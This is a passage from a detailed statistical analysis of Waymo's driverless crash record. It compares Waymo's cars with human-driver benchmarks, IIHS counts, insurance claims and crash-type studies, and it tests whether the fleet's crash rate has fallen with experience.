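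| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had an estimated 404. Obeying signals and giving way cannot alone explain so large a reduction, because other drivers cause many intersection crashes, for example by running red lights. Waymo's cars must also be avoiding many collisions that someone else would have caused.

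Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but almost half of those that Waymo's cars had, probably because a driver can do much more to avoid hitting the car ahead than to avoid being hit from behind. Every simple rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, and the human benchmark counts both. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but was struck as often as the average car, would therefore have about 50% fewer of these crashes, which is close to Waymo's 48% reduction. Waymo's table does not separate the two roles, but the explanation fits Teoh and colleagues' finding that Level 4 vehicles struck something in only 68 of 736 crashes.

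The pattern is similar for crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle. Waymo's cars had 12 such intersection crashes against an expected 241, and no single-vehicle crashes against an expected 54. Front-to-rear crashes were 41% below the human benchmark. The differences for head-on crashes (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) are too small to rule out chance.

### Good practice and the limits Waymo admits

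Waymo designed its comparison to follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of past crashes rather than forecasts. Scanlon and co-authors published the checklist in 2024. They include Waymo employees as well as Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, so Waymo helped write the recommendations it follows. The checklist is now being turned into an international standard.

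*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) summarises the checklist's central requirement, which is that researchers should use the same crash outcomes for automated vehicles and human drivers and account for geography, road type, driving conditions and the system's operating domain. The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one fleet goes 1 million miles per crash where human drivers go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first fleet's crash rate is 25% lower than theirs and the second's is 50% lower.

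Waymo meets these requirements only as far as the human data allow. It has driven too little on freeways for a statistical comparison, so its results apply only to other roads. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results cannot show how the cars would compare with human drivers in a northern winter.

The benchmark also does not account for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages and do not show when people drive. The comparison therefore understates the safety of Waymo's cars if they do an unusually large share of their driving at night, because the benchmark is then too low, and overstates it if they drive mostly by day.

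A robotaxi also carries fewer people who could be hurt, because it never has a driver and is empty between trips. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger. Having fewer occupants lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an air bag deployment are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the gap.

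Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. For evidence on deaths, it cites a simulation study that reconstructed real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the deaths human drivers now cause. But because the study included only crashes that human drivers had, it cannot show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a human driver would have avoided.

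## Independent checks and the dispute over the human baseline

Waymo chose the human benchmark behind its 82% reduction in injury crashes, including the adjustments that raise the benchmark. Other researchers, some of them working with Waymo's staff, have compared its cars with human drivers using police records, insurance claims and the mix of crash types. They also put Waymo's crash rate below the average human driver's, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which human crashes they count.

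### The Insurance Institute's count

The main outside check is the IIHS study of July 2026, in which Teoh and colleagues used the company's description of each of 736 crashes to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted any crash in which an air bag deployed, but a complaint of pain usually wasn't enough if the person left the scene. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, because a light knock can disable a robotaxi but leave an ordinary car drivable.

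Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, counting each vehicle involved and leaving out freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (per million miles) | Human rate | Difference |
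|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result tells us almost nothing because Waymo drove only about half a million miles there. It had two crashes, and human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. How the miles are divided between cities has little effect on the overall figure. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the combined human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, and the reduction becomes 67%.

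Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the researchers had compared a few dozen Waymo crashes with millions of human ones, after discarding most of the automated-vehicle data. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, and 64 crashes are clearly fewer than the 203 expected at the human rate, so the imbalance is not a problem in itself. The filtering deserves more scrutiny, because excluding crashes that the researchers judged too minor lowered Waymo's rate but not the human rate.

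They set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in this way. Waymo's advantage would disappear if they were wrong about 139 of the 308. They also counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and these make up 39 of the 64 remaining crashes. Without the doubtful cases, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate.

Some of the federal reports mention police involvement, which offers a partial check. Teoh and colleagues found this in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. Those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, although they took the percentages as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction is 59% instead of 68%. Police may be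 more likely to get involved when a car has no driver, so the true reduction could well be higher than 59%.

In 2024, Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, reported that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate. Waymo's researchers attributed this result, too, to the choice of threshold. The same effect appears in the Institute's data, which come from a count by people outside Waymo. Counting all 372 driverless crashes gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, but counting only the 64 that passed the test puts Waymo 68% below it.

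### Why the San Francisco figures are so far apart

According to the Institute, Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco is 35% lower than the human rate. Waymo reports a rate 90% lower than the human rate, but counts only crashes with injuries.

Injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix. Many minor collisions around San Francisco probably aren't reported to police, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage instead of California's $1,000, may explain some of the difference. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, they found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 1.27 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 75% lower, close to the reductions of 81% in Phoenix and 78% in Los Angeles, although it had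 only five such crashes in San Francisco.

The mileage figures are doubtful too. Official estimates of human driving in the San Francisco area rose 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in state reporting. If the estimate had stayed at its 2023 level, the 35% reduction would have been about 41%.

Even for injury crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 per million miles, is more than five times the Institute's 1.27. The steps between these two rates come from earlier research by Scanlon and co-authors at Waymo. The last column compares each human rate with Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67.

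| Human injury crashes counted | Rate (per million miles) | Waymo's 0.67 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, whole urban area (the Institute) | 1.27 | −47% |
| Police-reported, San Francisco only | 3.98 | −83% |
| San Francisco, with unreported crashes added | 5.82 | −88% |
| Weighted to where Waymo drives (current benchmark) | 6.71 | −90% |

The choice of area makes the largest difference, raising the human rate about threefold. The Institute used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars at the time drove roughly within San Francisco County. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as reasonable, since people drive all over it, and easy to define. But it includes safer suburban driving, so it understates Waymo's advantage. Some of the threefold gap arises because the Institute included all types of vehicle and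 had to match crashes to the area by place name, since many California records lacked coordinates.

Adding unreported crashes raises the rate by another 46%. The last step, from 5.82 to 6.71, adds 15%, but it reflects both the weighting and newer data. Waymo (2023) gave a San Francisco benchmark of 5.55 in an earlier release, so the figure had changed before the company introduced the weighting.

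The 47% reduction in the first row is too low to be a fair estimate, because Waymo's rate of 0.67 includes any crash with an alleged injury, whether or not anyone called the police, while the human rate of 1.27 includes only injuries in police reports. The row is useful as a lower limit, since even this human rate, the least favourable to Waymo of those listed, is almost twice Waymo's.

In other cities, the two benchmarks are much closer. Waymo assumes that 68% of injury crashes are reported to police, so dividing the Institute's rates by 0.68 makes the two benchmarks comparable.

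| City | Institute's human injury rate | Divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the gap. This may be partly coincidence, because the areas and years also differ, but it suggests that Waymo's method doesn't inflate the human rate everywhere. The dispute over area mainly concerns San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the injury crashes Waymo says it has avoided.

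Replacing only the San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 with 1.87 would cut Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%. Using the Institute's unadjusted rates in all four cities, and leaving out Atlanta, would cut it to 53%. The 53% figure is based on all alleged injuries for Waymo but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers, so the true reduction is probably well above it.

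### Insurance claims

Insurance data don't depend on whether anyone calls the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for harm that the car allegedly caused. If another driver hits a robotaxi at a red light, the crash would not normally lead to a claim against Waymo. Liability claims are therefore better than police reports for measuring the crashes that Waymo's cars cause, but worse for measuring all the crashes they are in.

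The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) announced that it found no bodily injury claims, and that property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers. The absence of injury claims is weaker evidence than it sounds, because human drivers would have had only about four over the same distance, judging from the rate of roughly one per million miles in the second study. At that rate, chance alone would produce zero claims about 2% of the time.

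The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and four cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that there were nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Those numbers were 88% and 92% below the human benchmark, which the researchers matched to Waymo's driving by zip code. With only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

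Di Lillo and colleagues also tested whether Waymo had fewer claims only because its cars were newer. Recent models have better brakes and warning systems than the average car, and some brake automatically in an emergency. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Those newer human-driven cars had perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car, so modern equipment can account for only a small part of the difference.

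Swiss Re led both studies, but they were not independent of Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors and four of the second's six also co-wrote Waymo's 2023 crash study, which was written entirely by Waymo employees. The claims data add a measure of crashes that uses neither police reports nor the descriptions Waymo files with NHTSA.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it can include operators that publish no mileage. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because the data on human drivers end in 2024, the comparison was limited to 828 incidents, 576 of them with no human driver on board.

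Two differences between driverless and human crashes appeared under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

A small share does not mean a low rate, though. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, of which 20 involve a single vehicle. Over the same distance, one fleet has 40 crashes, 4 of them single-vehicle, and another has 200 crashes, 20 of them single-vehicle. In both fleets, 10% of crashes are single-vehicle, half the human share. Jang's method would therefore give the same result for both, even though the first fleet has 60% fewer crashes than human drivers and the second has twice as many.

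Rear-end crashes come closer to giving a rate. In two-car rear-end crashes, human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. If the number of times a fleet is struck is proportional to how much it drives, that number can stand in for the missing mileage. Among crashes above a set severity, Jang found that automated vehicles struck another car 0.12 times for each time they were struck, or about once for every eight.

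The assumption about being struck is the weak point, because a car that brakes abruptly will be hit more often, which makes its ratio look better. The Institute's mileage-based figures help check for this. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars. That reduction could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Waymo's cars were hit unusually often. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead only twice in the Institute's data, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

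Jang's results are also mostly about Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the incidents with no driver on board. When Jang excluded Waymo, the rear-end ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45.

The language model also made errors. Its crash types matched the reports' coded fields in only 74% of cases. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these, apparently because it followed the wording of the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. The Institute's researchers had to rely on these descriptions, many of them partly blacked out, to judge which crashes were serious.

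### Empty cars

Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the Institute's study, 31 involved an empty car, so it had no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues accept that this is one reason for the low injury rate, but they could not correct for it because they had no separate mileage for occupied cars.

Their crash counts still allow a rough estimate. Of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo car was occupied, 15 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of the 31 in which it was empty. If the empty cars' crashes had been as likely to have one of these outcomes, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85 such crashes over the same distance, so the correction lowers the reduction from 75% to 66%. A similar correction would lower Waymo's current figure from 82% to about 75%.

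Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in severity to empty cars. This gap concerns only how often a crash injures someone once it has happened, so the figure is not a share of Waymo's overall safety advantage. Among crashes above the severity threshold, 65.6% of the human drivers' crashes involved an injury, compared with 28.1% of the driverless cars' crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. For occupied driverless cars, the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap by 42%, to 21.8 points. Jang warns that this correction may introduce its own bias, because cars carrying passengers may use different roads, at different times and speeds, from empty cars.

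Putting fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, which is close to what Hubbard reported for Waymo in California, it drives two miles for each mile it carries someone. At an injury crash rate 82% below the human rate, those two miles would produce about 36% of the injury crashes expected in one mile of human driving. The reduction is therefore about 64% compared with a private car that makes the trip with no empty miles.

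### Which human drivers?

A common objection to using the average driver as the baseline is that a machine should have to beat a sober, attentive person, a view summed up in the title of Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Waymo replies that comparison with the average driver shows how its cars change safety on today's roads, which is the usual test for new safety equipment. In simulations, Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard.

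Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because official statistics do not show how many miles they drive. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired, distracted and reckless drivers account for a tenth of all miles but half of the vehicles in injury crashes. The remaining drivers would then have a rate of 2.1 per million miles instead of the average 3.77, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 68% lower. For careful drivers to match Waymo, the worst tenth of driving would have to account for about 84% of the crashed vehicles. That is hard to believe, partly because careless drivers also hit careful ones.

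Professional drivers may be a fairer comparison, because a robotaxi ride is likely to replace a trip with one of them. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* presented the result as a challenge to claims that robotaxis would make the city safer.

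The comparison appears to rest on only three Waymo crashes, since Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a single crash makes up a third of the case against Waymo. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed a person in one of them, and the car it struck then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. Including this crash isn't necessarily wrong, since crash databases also count human drivers who are hit in the same way, but excluding it lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.0. With all three crashes included, uncertainty in Waymo's count alone gives the ratio a Poisson interval of 0.3 to 4.4, so the data cannot show which group is safer.

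The researchers also compared Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, where the roads and traffic are different. In a note in Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, the researchers acknowledge discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes.

A comparison within one city avoids the first of these problems. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate in San Francisco than human Uber drivers. The data covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles, too few to draw firm conclusions about injuries. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, so the comparison with these drivers remains the least settled.

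### How independent the evidence is

Electrek welcomed the IIHS study partly because Waymo employees had written the company's earlier papers. The Institute's researchers independently chose the human-driver data and which crashes to count. But they took Waymo's mileage from a paper by Waymo employees, and two of the three researchers had co-written the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. Waymo's website also quotes the Institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

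None of this suggests that the result is wrong. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one, and anyone can download its list of crashes and check it against the federal reports. An outside audit of the mileage would still be valuable because every crash rate in these studies depends on that figure.

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answered that we do not know, while The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view. Both can be right, because one title refers to automated vehicles in general and the other only to Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other operators, or even to Waymo in cities it has not yet entered.

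## Whether Waymo's crash rate has fallen with experience

Waymo's driverless mileage grew 38-fold between October 2023 and June 2026, so its record is the best available test of whether an automated fleet crashes less as it gains experience. Since late 2025, its injury crash rate has been about a fifth lower than before. Chance could explain that drop, and the benchmark rate for humans doing the same driving seems to have fallen almost as much. Crashes in which an air bag deployed show no clear trend. Waymo (2026) said in June that its safety performance "remains strong", which fits these figures.

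### The running totals

Waymo publishes totals about every three months, each covering all of its driverless miles so far. The air bag columns count crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle. All rates are per million miles.

| Data up to | Miles (millions) | Injury rate | Human benchmark | Difference | Air bag rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 2.80 | −80% | – | – | – |
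| September 2025 | 127.2 | 0.74 | 3.97 | −81% | 0.31 | 1.66 | −82% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The gap between Waymo and human drivers has hardly changed. But the first row, which matters most for judging a long-term trend, is by far the least certain. Waymo announced an injury rate of 0.41 in December 2023, and the final version of the study included one more crash, which raised the rate to 0.6. The increase to today's 0.67 is almost two-thirds when measured from 0.41, but about a tenth when measured from 0.6. With only four crashes in 7.14 million miles, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1.43.

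The first row also predates Waymo's October 2024 changes to its injury count and benchmark. Waymo's release notes (2025) list six older crashes that were reclassified as injury crashes at that time, and some of them may belong in the first row. Most of the increase in the benchmark from 2.80 to 3.97 comes from weighting it by location, not from more dangerous roads.

### Separating the periods

Running totals can hide a recent change, but subtracting one release's totals from the next release's gives the crashes and miles between the two. Waymo's web page shows rates instead of crash counts, but multiplying a city's rate by its miles gives the count. In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo reported 0.90 injury crashes per million miles over 37.9 million miles up to December 2025, which is 34 crashes.

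The next table covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Atlanta joined the comparison only in March 2026.

| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Rate | Air bag crashes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.38 |
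| April to June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 | 13 | 0.27 |

A steady injury rate of 0.67 would quite often produce counts this uneven, so the apparent fall in the rate could be due to chance. The latest figure may also rise, because people sometimes report an injury months later. For one of the six reclassified crashes, the original report listed no injuries but a revised report listed some.

The air bag crash rate moves up and down with no pattern, and whether it rises or falls overall depends on where the record is divided. It rises from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles if the new period starts in January 2026, and falls from 0.31 to 0.29 if it starts in October 2025. Waymo's website illustrates a statistical point with 34 air bag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate of 0.48, which could suggest a much larger fall. But the 34 is probably an illustration or a count made on a different basis, because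 the total had reached only 39 by 127.2 million miles. That would leave five crashes for the 56 million miles in between, less than half the rate of any later period.

Dividing the injury crashes by city shows whether the fall comes from one place.

| City | Crashes to December 2025 | Rate | Crashes, January to June 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 41 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.48 |
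| Los Angeles | 34 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.39 |
| All four | 122 | 0.71 | 54 | 0.59 |

The crash rate in the first half of 2026 was 0.82 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 1.13. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 13%, including no change.

Waymo's injury crash rate fell in all four cities, which would happen about one time in 16 if nothing had changed. Los Angeles, where the rate is highest, also made up a larger share of the new miles. If each city had kept its old rate, the cars would have had about 69 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, but they had 54, which is 22% fewer. This is the best evidence in Waymo's figures that its driving has improved, though chance could still explain it.

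### What happened to the human benchmark

At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 666 injury crashes over the miles Waymo's cars drove up to December 2025 and about 302 over the miles since. The benchmark rate fell 16% between the two periods, from 3.90 to 3.28 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in both periods. They had 83% fewer air bag crashes than the benchmark in the first period and 78% fewer in the second, but the second figure is based on only 30 crashes.

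Almost all of the fall in the injury benchmark comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the implied human rate drops from 7.47 to 5.30 per million miles. One possible reason is that Waymo may have added miles in quieter parts of the Bay Area, where everyone crashes less. If so, its lower crash rate would reflect easier roads, and its advantage over human drivers would be unchanged.

Alternatively, Waymo may have updated the human data behind the benchmark. In that case, the lower human rate should apply to the earlier miles too. If the June 2026 benchmark for each city were applied to both periods, Waymo's reduction would be 80% up to December 2025 and 84% since then, a modest improvement. Waymo publishes a file of the human crash counts and its own miles for each half-square-mile map cell, so a researcher could find out which explanation is right by comparing successive versions.

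### What a 20% learning curve would predict

Waymo's average injury crash rate since the start of its driverless operation was 0.6 at 7.14 million miles and 0.67 at 271.3 million miles. If the rate had fallen by 20% with every doubling of miles, the average would have dropped over those 5.25 doublings to 31% of its original value (0.8^5.25), or about 0.19.

That comparison depends on the first study's count of four crashes. If all six of the reclassified crashes also happened in those first miles, the early rate was 1.4 and the curve predicts 0.43 today. The actual rate is still about 50% higher than that, but chance might account for the difference because the starting count is only ten crashes.

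Comparing the two halves of the record avoids this problem. Waymo's cars drove 127.2 million miles in the four cities up to September 2025 and 135.5 million from then to June 2026, so the second period roughly doubled the total. On a 20% curve, each doubling of miles cuts the average crash rate since the start to 0.8 of what it was. With two equal periods, the second period's rate would have to be 0.6 times the first's, because the average of 1 and 0.6 is 0.8. Waymo's rate in the second period was 0.82 times the first's, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.10, which just excludes the predicted 0.6.

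Waymo's crash rate has therefore probably not fallen by 20% with each doubling of its driverless miles. Slower learning remains possible.

### How many miles a clear answer would need

An analyst can estimate in advance how many crashes are needed to detect a given fall in the crash rate. The test compares the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two periods' rates with its standard error, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the crash counts in the two periods. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 95% confidence level, the logarithm of the true ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

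A 20% fall changes the logarithm of the crash rate by −0.223, so detecting it requires a standard error of no more than about 0.08. With equal mileage in both periods, that requires about 354 injury crashes in the first and 284 in the second. At Waymo's rate of roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, each period would have to cover about 500 million miles, or a billion in total.

Waymo added about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace it would reach a billion in early 2030, though a growing fleet will get there sooner. If learning starts from zero miles, a 20% fall in the crash rate between two equal periods corresponds to a fall of only about 10% per doubling of total miles.

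Detecting a 40% fall, which a 20% curve predicts between two equal periods, takes much less driving. It requires about 130 injury crashes, and the four cities had 176 by June 2026.

Air bag crashes are less than half as common as injury crashes, so detecting the same fall in them would take more than twice as many miles. Counting minor collisions would be quicker, but the federal reporting rules changed in 2025, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

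### The Institute's yearly rates

In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study, Teoh and colleagues found 16 possibly police-reportable crashes in 9.1 million driverless miles in 2023, and 47 in 40.0 million miles in 2024. The rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The ratio of the 2024 rate to the 2023 rate has an interval from 0.38 to 1.18, so chance could explain this fall too.

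Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco, the only two cities with substantial driving in both years. San Francisco, where the rate was higher, also provided a larger share of the miles in 2024, so expansion into an easier city does not explain the overall fall. If both cities had kept their 2023 rates, Waymo would have had about 65 crashes in the two cities in 2024 instead of 39.

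The injury crash rate fell more steeply, from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 (6 crashes) to 0.20 in 2024 (8 crashes in more than four times as many miles). If the true rate had stayed the same, a split this favourable to 2024 would occur about 3% of the time. However, the researchers could not tell whether anyone was hurt in seven further crashes. If most of those happened in 2024 and caused injuries, the drop would be much smaller.

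A year-by-year comparison with human drivers would be unreliable, because the official estimates of human mileage in Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024. Teoh and colleagues compare their overall result with those of two earlier studies and conclude that Waymo is "maintaining a level of safety" as it develops its technology and expands. They do not describe the yearly figures as a learning curve. The three studies used different methods, so comparing them could miss a moderate improvement or decline.

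The yearly rates and Waymo's later releases both suggest that crashes per mile have gradually fallen. The two sets of figures cannot be combined into one series because Waymo and the Institute count different crashes.

### The reported fall in Los Angeles

In October 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported a much steeper fall in Waymo's collision rate in Los Angeles County, from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reviewed the data, which come from a dashboard that the researcher Matthew Raifman and his colleagues built from government records. The number of collisions, however, rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, and had reached 186 for 2026 by 5 October. Waymo has emphasised the falling rate per mile, according to *Waymo Robotaxi* (Song, 2026).

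The starting figure of 57 is based on very little driving. Waymo's cars drove 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, according to the mileage Teoh and colleagues used. If the dashboard uses the same mileage, 57 per million is about eight collisions, and the interval runs from 25 to 113. The rate would be too high if any of the eight happened with a safety driver at the wheel, since the 140,000 miles do not include that driving.

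The later years have more data, and they show a fall from 13.7 collisions per million driverless miles in 2024 (69 in 5.0 million miles) to 6.7 in 2025 (219 in about 32.7 million). The drop is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the federal rule change of June 2025. California's new rules of April 2026 may affect the latest figures in the same way. How much of the fall is real depends on which records the dashboard uses and how it handles these changes.

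Most of these collisions are minor. Enrico reports that just over 80% of those in 2026 caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% involved a suspected serious one. The reporting changes did not affect injury crashes, and by Waymo's own figures the rate of these in Los Angeles fell only slightly, from 0.90 per million miles up to September 2025 to 0.84 since then. Waymo's cars may well have become better at avoiding minor collisions in a city that was new to them, but describing their progress as a tenfold fall would be misleading, because the starting rate is based on about eight collisions and the reporting rules changed at least once during the period.

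### Why the gap with human drivers has stayed the same

Part of the reason may be that Waymo's cars cause few of the crashes they are in. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless crashes and judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. If Waymo had prevented all ten, its crash rate would have fallen by only 16%. A larger fall would require its cars to avoid more of the crashes that other people cause, and a car can do little to prevent some of those. In 82 of the 186 collisions in Los Angeles in 2026, the robotaxi was standing still.

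If other drivers set a lower limit on Waymo's crash rate, the rate should fall most in the types of crash where Waymo's own driving matters more. The data show some sign of this. Front-to-rear and secondary crashes, which someone else often starts, together had a rate of 0.40 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.43 in the miles added since, including Atlanta. For all other types combined, the rate fell from 0.32 to 0.18.

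The second change is a 43% fall, with an interval from about 4% to 67%. The human benchmark for the same crash types fell by 13%, so easier roads may account for some of Waymo's fall. Choosing how to group the crashes after seeing the results can also easily produce a fall like this by chance. The next few releases will be a fairer test if researchers keep the same groups.

Alternatively, most of the learning may have taken place before the driverless record began, in simulation and in tests with safety drivers. The 20% curve predicted a ratio of 0.6 between the two halves of the record only because it left out this earlier work. If the work was equivalent to 20 million driverless miles, the curve predicts 0.70. If it was equivalent to 100 million, the prediction is 0.82, which matches the observed ratio. Nobody knows the right number, so the figures cannot show whether the fleet is still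 learning at the same speed per doubling of experience or has almost stopped.

Expanding into harder areas could also hide an improvement. Waymo has kept adding neighbourhoods, and its cars may handle some situations there less well. The city figures support this slightly, since Waymo's injury rate fell by 18%, or by 22% after adjusting for the growing share of driving in Los Angeles. But the human benchmark is lower for the new miles than for the old ones. If that difference reflects the roads and not a revision of the data, the new areas are safer for human drivers, and harder territory is a poor explanation.

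Changes in how often the cars are empty could instead make the fleet look as if it is improving. Going by the Institute's data on occupied and empty cars, if the share of crashes involving empty cars rose from 40% to 50%, the injury crash rate would fall by about 7% with no change in the driving. This could help explain why injury crashes have declined while air bag crashes have not.

Finally, Waymo's figures combine every version of its software and hardware. Waymo defends this on its website by saying that splitting up the miles makes the results less certain and that recent miles carry the most weight. Recent miles do dominate, since more than half of the 271.3 million miles date from after September 2025. But a safer version and a less safe one could still offset each other in the total. Waymo's published files give the month of each crash and the mileage by place, but they omit the software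 version and the monthly mileage. Outsiders can therefore compare one data release with the next, but they cannot check whether a particular update made the cars safer.

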